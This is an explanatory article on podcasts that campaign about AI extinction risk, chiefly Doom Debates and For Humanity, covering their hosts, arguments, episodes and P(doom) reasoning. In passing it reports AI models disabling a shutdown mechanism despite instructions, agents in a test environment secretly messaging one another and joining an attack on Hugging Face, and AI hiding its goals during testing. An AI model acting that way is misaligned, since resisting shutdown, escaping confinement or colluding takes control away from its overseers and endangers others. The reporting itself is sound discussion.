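# Doom Debates, For Humanity and other podcasts that campaign on AI extinction risk

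## What are these shows, and what do they mean by AI doom?

Doom Debates and For Humanity are podcasts, with video versions on YouTube, whose hosts argue that advanced artificial intelligence will probably kill everyone and that its development has to slow down or stop. For Humanity began in late 2023 and Doom Debates in mid-2024. Both hosts fear AI doom, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. People who think this is likely are called doomers. The word started as a taunt, but some of them now use it for themselves.

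Doom Debates and For Humanity are advocacy shows. Their hosts have already concluded that extinction is likely and that people should act now, and they make the shows to spread that view. AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is an ordinary interview show on the same subject. Since December 2020, its host, Daniel Filan, has talked to researchers about their papers, hoping to learn why each paper was written and how it might make a catastrophe less likely. Filan also takes the danger seriously, but his interviews don't depend on persuading anyone of a particular conclusion.

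Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, is a software engineer who runs a relationship-coaching company. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, a talk to a group of video makers, Shapira (2026) described "hate-listening" to podcasts on which prominent guests, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, dismissed the danger while the host nodded along. He started his own show so he could answer them. He looks for the best-informed guests he can get, asks why they don't put the chance of doom above 50%, and tries to change their minds. In the *Doom Debates* episode notes, he writes that the show's mission is to "raise mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" and to build a place for good debate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can.) Those aims can conflict because the show, unlike a neutral forum, has a stake in who wins. In *Would You Consider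 Supporting Doom Debates?*, a fundraising page from mid-2026, he hopes that everyone will come to hold a thoughtful position on extinction, "ideally one that doesn't dismiss it as meaningless or <1% chance".

John Sherman, who had won a Peabody Award as a television journalist, was running a media company, StoryFarm, when he read an essay in Time about AI and extinction in 2023. In Brockel Press' *John Sherman literally everyone on Earth will die that's what he wrote* (2023), a blog post by a friend, he called himself "an optimist to my core" and said that one article had overturned his outlook. He launched For Humanity late that year, according to Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. His production group describes it, in The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, as a podcast "for regular people" that is "solely about the threat of human extinction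 from AGI", with heroes, villains and advice on what listeners can do. The show's scope has since widened a little. Guests in 2026 included a woman who calls a chatbot her husband and a Virginia campaigner against data centres, though Sherman did explain to the campaigner the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

Shapira said in his talk that Sherman's was the only other show he knew of, accessible to a mainstream audience, whose host says outright that doom is likely. Shapira isn't the best source on how many competitors he has, but the genre is certainly small.

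### How 2023 set the stage

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires* (2023) reports more than 30,000 signatures. No pause followed, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as stuck in a "race to the bottom".

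Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had declined to sign the letter. He had by then spent some twenty years warning about machines smarter than people, and on 29 March 2023 he explained his decision in an essay for TIME. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for far too little. If anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a ceiling on computing power that would come down over the years. He also wanted governments to track every specialised chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In notes added over the next two days, he said that he meant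 lawful force by states to back a treaty, did not endorse unlawful violence, and had not proposed the first use of nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky also wrote that, according to his friends, when people outside the industry first heard about the risk, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build the technology. He found that saner than most of what he had heard from insiders. People who make a show for "regular people" hope their listeners will react the same way.

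In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field, all signed it. The statement gives no probability or date, which is presumably why people with very different views could sign it. It is good evidence that leading scientists take extinction seriously, but it doesn't support the line in For Humanity's description about AI killing all humans in as soon as two to ten years.

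Sherman had released his first episode by 1 November. Shapira spent part of that autumn arguing with AI optimists on Twitter. He recalls that a post about an expert's gloomy estimate could still go viral there because ChatGPT was new and people hadn't yet picked a side.

### The argument for doom

Yudkowsky's influence on the two hosts is not equal. Sherman met his ideas through one magazine article. Shapira found his blog posts at about 20, has read him ever since, and says he agrees with him on nearly everything important. But the argument on both shows is recognisably the one that Yudkowsky and MIRI make, and the fullest short version of it is MIRI's *The Problem*, which MIRI put on its website in February 2025. In outline:

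1. AI may come to exceed people at nearly all mental work.
2. Its goals may not match ours.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more power, and harder to reach after a shutdown.
4. If people lose control to such a system, they may never get it back.

Shapira has a longer list of steps, which he calls the Doom Train, but these four carry most of the weight.

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI that is good at AI research could help build its successor. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, an episode recorded at a conference in June 2026, Shapira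 (2026) defended the claim that "godlike" AI is coming soon. A challenger named Igor objected that training one might take more electricity than the Earth can supply. Shapira answered that a human brain runs on 20 watts. Igor then guessed that it wouldn't happen before 2032, which Shapira readily accepted, since his "soon" could extend to 2050.

The second step concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Engineers train a modern AI by running a process that adjusts an enormous number of internal values until the outputs score well. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can yet tell what goals the system has ended up with. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors purely for leaving descendants and produced creatures who like sugar and fat. That taste helped them leave descendants until people invented junk food.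 Testing is of limited help, because an AI that shares our aims and an AI that is hiding different aims until it can act on them will give the same answers. Shapira compares this to a student who gets an A by spotting the answers in a reflection.

Ishan, another challenger at the June session, seems to have made the better objection. He said that an untrained network has no leaning towards killing anyone, so training might just as well produce real concern for people as hide murderous goals. Shapira replied with an analogy to the origin of life, and Ishan said, fairly, that this assumed a lot and offered little evidence. MIRI's version holds up better because it doesn't depend on murderous goals. It requires only that training leaves the goals somewhat off target, and that a powerful enough system then pursues them very hard. Argument alone can't settle how far off target training leaves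 them.

The danger comes in at step three. Stockfish, a chess program, takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not out of hatred. Similarly, an AI with almost any long-term goal will do better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged and gathers resources, and people who try to interfere are then in the way. There is some experimental support for this. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told Sherman in 2026 about tests in which AI models were working through maths problems when a notice arrived that their computer was about to shut down. The models found the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it. When the researchers told them plainly to let the shutdown happen, a meaningful share still disabled it. This behaviour roughly matches the prediction, but Ladish also said that current models don't yet seem to have strong long-term goals, which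 the full argument requires.

For step four, MIRI suggests imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI expects people to lose to such an AI as surely as an 11th-century army would lose to a modern one, and extinction could follow without any malice. The AI might want the land and energy people live on, see people as possible builders of a rival AI, or make the planet too hot with its factories. Some economists' reasoning supports the opposite view, because under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

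Shapira adds his own claim that even if the first superintelligences are aligned, the world will settle into a deadly state afterwards. He tends to describe the threat as a computer virus that escapes its well-meaning author and is cleverer than anyone trying to stop it.

None of this gives a numerical probability. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a wiki article that sets out much the same steps, gives each premise a substantial probability but concludes only that the overall risk is "non-negligible". MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. They want an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down the most advanced AI projects, and a worldwide ban that could last for generations. PauseAI, a volunteer organisation, lobbies governments to pause the development of superintelligent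 AI, according to the show notes in MyPodcastData's *Doom Debates*. Accelerationists, or e/acc, want AI built as fast as possible. According to Shapira, who opposes them, they think superintelligence is unlikely to disempower humanity and that speeding up new technology is always the best choice.

### P(doom)

People show where they stand between those camps by giving their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI doom, usually without a fixed date. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview from mid-2026, Shapira calls it a subjective probability, like the odds a bettor gives on something that has never happened.

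The physicist David Deutsch has mocked the practice of putting a probability on doom as picking a number between zero and one, not too near either end. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, an interview from December 2023, Shapira replied that anyone who has to make decisions needs some number, and that a rough one is still not arbitrary. He argued that people may think 50% sounds invented, but most will agree that 0.01% is too low and would accept some figure in between. His own estimate was 50% by 2040, which he said could also be given as 10 to 90%. The interviewer, Theo Jaffee, wondered whether such fears are too high, given that eighty years of nuclear weapons had not wiped out humanity. Shapira replied that at a 1% risk each year, the chance of surviving eighty years is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%, so survival so far is not very surprising. His arithmetic is right,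 but those eighty years also do little to confirm that the annual risk is 1%.

This defence works better as an argument against very small numbers than as one for 50%, and Shapira more or less concedes this. In the 2026 interview he did not object to the 12% that he remembered Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, giving on his show. He says 50% partly to distance himself from guests who say 0.01%. By the time of that interview, he had also moved the date from 2040 to 2050 without changing the percentage.

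Comparing people's P(doom) figures can be misleading because they are often estimating different things. Shapira defines doom as a future that has lost more than 99% of its potential value, or that is worth less than the present, and some people might survive in either case. MIRI's 90% is for extinction if governments fail to act. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10 to 25% for AI development ending "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes. Sherman's figure, as The AI Risk Network described it in September 2026, is the chance that AI causes his own death. It was 75 to 80% that April, over two to five years, and has been as high as 85%. It fell to about 70% in September, in the week after an Anthropic researcher's public resignation set off a burst of activity in Congress, so it seems to depend partly on what he expects politicians to do.

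## How does For Humanity try to reach people outside technology?

John Sherman learned his trade in local television news, at WBAL-TV in Baltimore. The station won a Peabody in 2004 for its investigation of a treatment plant in Centreville, Maryland, that was leaking up to hundreds of thousands of gallons of sewage towards the Chesapeake Bay. Somebody had falsified the plant's records. According to the Peabody Awards citation, *Chesapeake Bay Pollution Investigation*, Sherman's team traced the motive to plans for new housing, from which people in town politics stood to profit. The team's reports helped to stall the building and remove officials from office. Sherman also investigated a company that had polluted drinking water, and he told TVWeek that after the exposure the government finally "did what it should have done 10 years before".

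On For Humanity, Sherman tells much the same story, in which powerful people are putting the public in danger, the public doesn't know, and officials will act once somebody draws enough attention to the danger. But in Centreville the sewage was already in the water, and he could point to the paperwork. Extinction is a forecast, so he has to find another way to make people feel the danger.

Some of that skill comes from his second career, at the video company StoryFarm. He was still its chief executive a year into the podcast, according to Center Maryland's *The Future of AI with John Sherman* (2024). The AI Risk Network, which now produces his shows, listed his expertise as "persuasion and narrative design" in an appeal for money on the funding site Manifund, although the project calls itself educational. Beau Kershaw, one of the photographers on the sewage story, was still travelling with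 him as a filmmaker in 2026.

### The early episodes

Sherman had taken his conclusion from Yudkowsky's essay, and in the first weeks he mostly tried to state it plainly. The notes to the second episode, from November 2023, define alignment as giving AI human goals and values, "stuff like, don't kill humans". The third episode was a 28-minute compilation of researchers, including Yudkowsky, discussing how little anyone knows about what goes on inside AI systems. The AI Risk Network's episode list shows a one- to three-minute trailer released at least a day before each of these episodes, which is roughly how television stations promote the evening news.

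For the sixth episode, Sherman re-edited a public debate held in Toronto that June. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio had argued that AI could threaten human existence, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell had argued against them. Sherman called the first pair "Team Save Us" and the second "Team Kill Us", and admitted in the notes that the names were his own. The names give listeners who can't judge the technical argument a side to take, as does the show's standing promise of heroes and villains. They are also unfair, because LeCun and Mitchell doubted that the danger was real, which was the question under debate.

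"Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk" followed in mid-December. In the episode notes, Sherman wrote that viewers had heard from the experts, and he asked what regular mothers thought. He also complained that "30-something tech dudes" believed they had "our authorization to toy with killing our children".

This is cleverer than it looks. A mother on the show doesn't need to know how engineers train a neural network, because the question has changed from whether AI will kill people to who gave these companies permission to risk it. Someone can reject Sherman's own 70 or 80% and still think that a 2% chance of killing other people's children requires asking them first. It is probably the best argument the show has for a general audience. (The episode can't establish what mothers in general think, of course.)

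Children have stayed near the centre of the show. In April 2025 Sherman interviewed a worried seventh grader together with the boy's mother and teacher. A month later Sherman took a job at the Center for AI Safety, which announced new podcasts that would use "humor, parental instinct" and other ways of reaching people far from universities and government. In the announcement, Sherman said that extinction from AI meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". It's hard to be frightened by an abstract word like "extinction" or a statistic about a species, but his description makes the listener picture particular people.

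The warning about time is meant to keep listeners from treating the problem as a distant one. Sherman gives it more authority by attributing it to the makers of AI, who he says "openly admit" that their work could kill everyone. In the notes of December 2023, the date was as soon as two years away. In June 2026, The AI Risk Network was still advertising the show with a figure of two to ten years. Nobody has refuted the claim, because it only concerns what could happen. But the deadline stays about as close as the years pass, and listeners have no way to tell when the claim would have been wrong.

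"This podcast is not journalism. But it's not opinion either," Sherman wrote in 2023, adding that he only strung together existing facts. The facts were mostly real, but he chose which ones to include, and the phrase "Team Kill Us" expresses an opinion.

In the first year, the host closed at least some episodes with what he called a "celebration of life", set to music, presumably to offset the fear and leave people with something to protect. One week in November 2024 he had to drop it because YouTube had flagged the song for copyright. He then gave listeners things to do: Thursday-night video meetings, links to activist groups, and monthly donations starting at a dollar.

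### How Sherman makes the case to a newcomer

Sherman often uses a shorter argument than MIRI's, based on curiosity rather than on goals and power. In April 2026, he suggested to the documentary filmmaker Daniel Roher that intelligence is curious by nature, and asked why a mind vastly cleverer than ours would let us stay in charge of it. Roher answered that such a mind might just as well become a benevolent guide.

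That reply works well against Sherman's version but less well against MIRI's, which doesn't depend on what intelligence is inherently like. Sherman replaces a claim about incentives with one about temperament, which makes his argument simple enough for anyone to follow in twenty seconds but also easier to answer.

Elena Schlossberg, the Virginia campaigner against data centres, heard the argument on the show a few weeks later. Sherman told her that the companies themselves say their models could cause extinction, that leading scientists agree, and that the developers don't fully understand what they are building. Then he added the point about curiosity. Schlossberg, a former school counsellor, thought intelligence includes self-awareness, which she didn't think current models had. But she thought people could come to rely on AI that made some enormous mistake and ended mankind. She compared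 this to WarGames, a film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than to Terminator. She agreed with Sherman on the need to slow down, which for her meant making data centres pay for their own power lines.

So she accepted the conclusion without the argument. That may be enough for a campaign, but it means that people who agree with Sherman may be thinking of something quite different from the danger he has in mind.

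### One episode from start to finish

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was one of Sherman's first guests, in November 2023. They talked about why ordinary people weren't more upset and how to speak to children about extinction. His third appearance, a 58-minute interview, came out on 25 September 2026 with a long write-up from The AI Risk Network.

The write-up opens with an incident from the summer of 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside an OpenAI test environment found an unauthorised way to message one another. Around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These figures come from an investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Yampolskiy had published a paper in 2012 on how one might keep a capable AI confined and why that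 might fail, and he told Sherman that he could now point to the incident and call his old worry "experimentally verified". This is a strong opening for listeners who think of AI risk as science fiction, but the incident only confirms that agents can escape confinement, which is far short of extinction.

Yampolskiy then draws a distinction simple enough for listeners to repeat. He says that if one person loves dogs and another hates them, they may be picturing a puppy and a pit bull, and that people who argue about "AI" have a similar misunderstanding. He proposes calling the harmless kind "tools", meaning narrow systems that somebody can check, such as a program that removes noise from a recording. "Agents" are general systems smarter than people, which he believes nobody can verify. He wants to promote tools and ban agents. A listener can therefore oppose superintelligence without giving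 up self-driving cars or the protein-structure software behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Sherman objected that narrow tools can become general as they improve. Yampolskiy agreed but thought the change would be easy to notice. If a self-driving car started to play chess and talk philosophy, he said, its makers could go back to an earlier version. The chatbots and coding assistants that most people now mean by AI are harder to classify, because they are neither narrow nor smarter than people at everything.

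In the middle of the interview, Yampolskiy says alignment isn't well defined, because nobody has settled whose values the system should share or what happens when those values change. He says even an aligned system might meet another agent, learn something new and drop its original values. He also thinks it's lucky that researchers have made so little progress in understanding how models work internally, because a capable AI could use that knowledge to improve itself much faster.

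Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, had repeated a rumour on television that escaped agents had planted self-replicating code all over the internet, which he had heard from an unnamed head of a laboratory. On the show, Yampolskiy said he hadn't looked into it. The network's writers did, and they reported that journalists had found much smaller traces, with copying confirmed only inside the agents' own infrastructure. They also list their sources. This is a real change from the 2023 notes, but people who only watch the video may not see it.

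The political proposal is a treaty between the United States and China that would make general superintelligence illegal everywhere. Yampolskiy thinks China's leaders might agree out of self-interest, since a superintelligence would kill them too.

The closing request to the audience is to send the episode to one person who says they "like AI" and ask which kind they mean. This fits with Sherman's statement in 2025 that anyone who can talk about AI risk at home is already part of the solution. Almost anyone can do it, though it is very hard to know whether it does any good.

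### Is the show still only about extinction?

In June 2026, Sherman's standing description of the podcast still gave extinction as its only subject, but episodes had gone beyond it by November 2024. One that month was about how people might put computer implants in their bodies to keep up with AI, and one in January 2025 on protecting children covered deepfakes as well as extinction.

The show's range grew from there. In June 2025 he spent nearly two hours discussing whether AI is alive with Cameron Berg, a researcher at the company AE Studio. Berg had repeatedly asked a leading model to focus on its own focus, a bit like a person meditating. He also showed that adjusting the parts of a system linked to deception could switch it from calling itself just a machine to claiming awareness. This shows how little developers understand of what happens inside their own models. But a chess program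 can win without feelings, and the argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't require AI to be conscious either.

Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist, was a guest in December 2025 and kept much closer to the stated subject. They discussed checking who is using large amounts of computing power, and Foster's worry that anonymous, encrypted computing could let a rogue AI run undetected, though they also talked about a possible financial bubble and the energy that data centres use. Later that month Jacob Ward, a journalist, talked about people losing the habit of making their own decisions.

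"My AI Husband", from February 2026, has the least to do with extinction of any of these episodes. Dorothy Bartomeo, a mechanic and mother of five, began using ChatGPT for help with coding and fell in love with what she calls its personality layer. When OpenAI withdrew the model, she grieved, spoke to her doctor and contacted crisis support. The AI Risk Network lists nine topics for the episode, the last of which is whether advanced AI would help or harm humanity.

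By September 2026 the show's guests included David Senter, a Texas farmer, who described wells running dry near data centres. He also said that a friend of his, a rural fire chief, planned to let a battery fire in one of these buildings burn. The five points in the network's summary of that episode cover farmland, water, fire codes, livestock and local opposition, and none mentions extinction.

At least some of this is strategic. In March 2026 Sherman interviewed Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety. Trippenbach had search data in which AI extinction drew less interest than jobs, children and suicide, and suggested that "this isn't fair" might move people more than "we're all going to die". He advised saying different things to different audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Seismic's own research found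 the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. If that's right, a show only about extinction covers the subject its audience cares about least. The other topics bring people in, and Sherman can then raise extinction, as he did with Schlossberg. He debated this choice with another campaigner in Brussels that spring.

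The risk is that people drawn in by other complaints about AI never become concerned about extinction. A town that doesn't want a data centre will be content if the company builds it two states away, which wouldn't slow AI down. Bartomeo wants her model back. These guests share some of Sherman's opponents but not necessarily his aim, so it seems generous to count every episode about AI's harms as one about extinction.

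### The AI Risk Network

On 16 July 2025 Sherman's YouTube channel changed its name from For Humanity to The AI Risk Network, with For Humanity as one of five planned shows. This meant a new programme could start with the about 200,000 subscribers For Humanity already had. GuardRailNow, a non-profit based in Baltimore, is behind the network, whose mission statement for volunteers and donors is still about extinction.

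The new shows target different audiences, much as Trippenbach would later recommend. Last Laugh uses comedians to get past people's denial. Am I? continues the conversation about machine consciousness. Unsafe Mode is for parents. The AI Risk Network's *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, an advert for a volunteer presenter, describes the plan for the show. Every other week the hosts would spend about an hour on something families already have to deal with, such as deepfakes, social media or the future of school. The volunteer didn't have to be an expert, but had to be a parent and "gravely concerned about AI extinction risk".

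Sherman presents the news programme, Warning Shots, with Liron Shapira of Doom Debates and Michael Zafiris, who runs a channel called Lethal Intelligence. Zafiris is best known for an animated guide that Shapira recommends in his Doom Debates notes as the ultimate video introduction to existential risk from AI. A "warning shot" is an AI accident bad enough to alarm everyone while there is still time to act. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Sherman in October 2025 that the head of one big AI company saw a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best hope. The page for The AI Risk Network's *Coding Is OVER*, an episode from early 2026, has links for taking action and donating, and a question for viewers about which warning shot would finally make society slow down.

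*Warning Shots*, The AI Risk Network's weekly news round-up, runs for about half an hour and comes out on Sundays. The network offers it on the Doom Debates and Lethal Intelligence channels as well as its own, so each host can gain viewers from the others. An episode from April 2026 covered seven stories. In one, people on Discord, a chat service, had got into a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its web address. In another, a robot had run a half marathon faster than any human. The accompanying article linked all seven to the single question of who is actually in control. That question fits the story about the Anthropic model very well but the one about the robot less well, and listeners who hear the news framed this way every week will tend to see loss of control everywhere.

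The three hosts sometimes disagree, mostly because of Shapira. In an episode from mid-2026, he argued that AI would make workers more productive and raise wages on average, as machines have for two hundred years. Sherman replied that if ninety-five out of a hundred doctors lost their jobs, they would offer to do the other five's work for less. Shapira conceded that the gains so far go mainly to people who build AI, such as electricians in data centres, and that the situation becomes frightening once machines can do everything. Later, when they discussed reports that OpenAI was filming people at home to train its models, Zafiris compared the practice to raising a child with hidden cameras in every room. Shapira wasn't bothered, since he already lets AI watch him exercise at the gym. He worries about whether anyone will be able to stop AI.

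## How does a Doom Debates episode work?

Liron Shapira often argued on Twitter before he had a show. He had programmed since he was nine, studied computer science and founded small software companies. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a joint episode with another podcast, Shapira recalls going to Yudkowsky's house once a week for about eight weeks in 2009 to work beside him, because Yudkowsky got more done with company. Shapira already accepted the argument for doom, but until ChatGPT changed his mind, he assumed that humanity had decades to deal with it.

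In 2023 Shapira debated a group of accelerationists in a live audio session on Twitter. He also debated George Hotz, a hacker who had founded a self-driving car company. Yudkowsky had debated Hotz a couple of weeks earlier, and Shapira (2026) writes in *Why I Started Doom Debates* that some viewers thought he had done better than Yudkowsky. He started asking people he was arguing with online to record a video with him for his personal channel. Producers at Dr. Phil, a television talk show, and Jubilee, a YouTube company that stages arguments between strangers, invited him to speak for the doomers.

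Hate-listening finally pushed Shapira into making his own show, which he says he could have called Someone Is Wrong on the Internet. He first planned a video version of his Twitter "slap fights", with whoever turned up in his messages. Then he debated the economist Robin Hanson, the chemist Lee Cronin and Keith Duggar, who co-hosts a popular podcast on machine learning, and decided that none of them was really a better debater than he was. Shapira says he doesn't feel like a debating genius and just finds other people "inexplicably bad" at it. As both host and contestant, he isn't well placed to judge that, but that belief explains why he stopped thinking of the show as a hobby and began to pursue famous opponents.

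### Inside an episode

Doom Debates had 167 episodes by June 2026, with a median length of an hour and 17 minutes, according to Play Podcasts. Shapira prepares heavily for about half of them. Before he debated the economist Noah Smith, he loaded thousands of words of Smith's blog posts into an app that reads them aloud. He may listen to eight hours of such material in the week before a recording. He takes notes and turns them into a long outline full of quotations, so that he can ask guests what they meant by a particular sentence. For example, he read one guest a line from the guest's own video complaining of "scammers and grifters" who sell AI doom for profit, and asked, "Are you calling me a scammer?"

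Shapira prepared hardest for Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the same subject in 2008. He reread Hanson's work and recorded a practice debate in which he took Hanson's side against someone else. Rationalists call this an ideological Turing test, which you pass if you state your opponent's view so well that listeners think you believe it. When a guest's field is too specialised to learn in a week, Shapira asks the guest to help write the outline. This probably improves the questions, but it also gives the guest some say in them.

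Each recording takes about twelve hours to edit. Shapira and his producer, Ori, spend a couple of those hours on the first minute, because more than half of the audience leaves during it. In *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, an episode by Shapira (2026), that minute is a string of the liveliest moments from the conversation. It stops just before the guest gives his final probability of doom. (The title has already given away which way it moved.)

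The guest was Steven Bonnell, a political streamer who calls himself Destiny and who had no firm opinion about AI. After a short welcome, Shapira asked the question he asks nearly everyone, "What's your P(doom)?" Destiny asked what counted as doom and by when. Shapira suggested something like permanently extinguishing humanity's future, but otherwise let him interpret the question as he liked. Destiny put the chance that no humans would be left in a hundred years, from AI or anything else, at less than 1%. Later Shapira asked about the next ten years, and at the end about AI doom in the next twenty. A listener who wants to know how far a guest has moved has to check that the guest was answering the same question both times.

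Shapira then split the argument into two questions, whether AI could doom us and whether it would. Destiny agreed almost at once that it could, and he didn't think greater intelligence would make an AI kind. But he put the risk over the next ten years below 1%, and said he was going on "vibes". He had seen nothing from AI that looked like a threat to humanity.

The host then has to find the crux, the point where changing one side's mind would also change its conclusion. With Destiny, the crux seemed to be whether people would recognise the danger in time, as he thought they had with nuclear weapons. Shapira's core technique is "double crux", according to the show notes collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*. Each person looks for a claim that would change their own mind if it turned out to be false, and ideally they find one that works for both.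 They can then argue about that claim alone. This requires people to show an opponent where they are vulnerable, and Shapira complains that most guests would rather be evasive, like pundits.

Destiny also asked where Shapira himself dropped out of the argument. Shapira said he doesn't, so Destiny spent part of the hour questioning him. Near the end, Shapira asks for the probability again to see whether it has changed.

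The episode notes end with a standing appeal. In 2024 Shapira asked people to subscribe, and sometimes pointed them to the chat server of PauseAI, a group he belongs to. By 2026 the standard text also asked for donations. He seldom asks viewers to take a specific political action, because he doesn't know which would do the most good. He suggests that they share the show, on the theory that politicians will pay attention once it is popular. This suggestion also benefits his show, though he admits he doesn't have a better one.

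Shapira places his episodes on a continuum from interview to debate. He describes those with guests he broadly agrees with, such as Yudkowsky, as about 80% interview and 20% debate. The Hanson episode was near the debate end. Even debates involve interviewing, because Shapira can't attack a position until he has got the guest to state it clearly. Viewers sometimes compliment him on his interviewing, which surprises him. He thinks his show gives people a clearer idea of what his guests believe than they can get anywhere else, because hosts of friendly podcasts don't test those beliefs.

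### The Doom Train

Shapira nearly called the show Doom Train, after the way he organises the argument as a series of claims that a person has to accept to reach a high P(doom). Each claim is a stop where a sceptic may get off, and anyone who accepts them all should think doom is likely.

At Manifest, a conference in June 2025, he rode the train with a live audience. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, took part and went home to work out his own answers. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) listed Shapira's eleven stops, each worded as a reason not to expect doom, and gave most of them a probability. He revised some of the figures before riding the train again on the show, in the episode that Shapira called *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. These are the numbers that he brought to it:

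| Stop | Robins's probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% |
| 5. We have a safe AI development process | 20% |
| 6. AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | counted with stop 5 |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% |
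| 8. Superalignment is a tractable problem | 20% |
| 9. Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% |
| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | no figure |

"Superalignment" means aligning a superintelligence. The final stop is for people who object to the whole exercise, for example because they think nobody can sensibly predict the end of the world.

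The list makes it easy to see where two people differ. Robins and Shapira were close on most items but far apart on moral goodness, to which Shapira gave 2%. Shapira holds the orthogonality thesis, the view that a mind of any intelligence can have any goals, so a brilliant AI could be as ruthless as a psychopath. Robins thought there might be moral truths that a clever enough mind would discover. After several minutes discussing psychopaths and evolution, Robins said Shapira could plausibly argue him down to 20% or even 15%, though he would first want to hear from someone who believed the claim more strongly.

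Other guests get off at other stops. Hanson gets off at the first because he can imagine a century passing without superintelligence. Shapira puts the computer scientist Yann LeCun near the end of the line, among people who accept that alignment is hard but expect engineers to manage it. Guests hardly ever change their minds, so Shapira thinks much of the show's value is in cataloguing their positions, which he compares to sequencing each guest's "doom DNA".

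In June 2025 Shapira also released an episode that set out a longer list of 83 places to get off. Eneasz Brodski, a host of the podcast in the joint episode, said he had "train fatigue" and would have preferred to hear only about each guest's one or two biggest stops. Shapira thought this was a fair point. Going through every stop suits a newcomer like Destiny, but a regular listener must have heard some of these exchanges many times.

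### Multiplying the stops

A listener can turn the train into a calculation. Suppose the argument has eight successive steps, and someone gives each a 90% chance of being true, given that all the earlier ones are. The chance that all eight are true is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%, so this person finds every step very likely but concludes that doom probably won't happen. Small differences in confidence change the result a lot: with 80% at each step it would be 17%, and with 95% it would be 66%.

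Each step's probability is also estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps are true. If AI is much cleverer than people and has goals of its own, it is more likely that nobody can switch it off. Anyone who estimates each step as though the earlier ones might be false will often multiply numbers that are too low.

The result also depends on how the person who chose the steps divided them. If each of the eight steps is split in two and someone still assigns 90% to each, the answer falls from 43% to 19%, although nothing about AI has changed. To be consistent, they would have to raise the figure for each half-step to about 95%, and people tend not to do this. Shapira's long list shows the same effect. A passenger who sees only a 1% chance of getting off at each of 83 stops has a 43% chance of reaching the end, and with a 2% chance at each stop, that falls to 19%. A commenter on the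 political writer Richard Hanania's blog observed that the probability of doom automatically approaches zero as the arguments against it pile up. The commenter did not seem to see this as a problem, but it should worry anyone who writes such a list.

When a guest presented a multi-step calculation that came to 2.6%, Shapira suggested that he might have committed the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The idea is that you can make almost any prediction look unlikely by breaking it into enough stages, being reluctant to give any of them 99%, and forgetting that the same result could come about in another way.

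A doomer can use the same method to argue the opposite. Merging the eight steps into four, each still at 90%, raises the probability of doom to 66%. The doomer can also list the things that have to go right for people to survive. If there are five, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the probability of survival is only 33%.

Robins's estimate depends heavily on how the stops are connected. If all the stops in the table formed a single chain, his chance of doom would be between 5 and 6%. But his 80% for peace applies only if somebody has solved superalignment, so it doesn't reduce the risk from an unaligned AI. Robins drew a flowchart instead and got 38%. He then cut this to 3% because earlier predictions of doom had failed, skilled forecasters had given very low numbers, and people inside AI companies seemed fairly calm. Shapira objected that he could raise the figure again by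 adding considerations of his own, such as the Earth's record of mass extinctions. By the end, Robins had moved to 8%.

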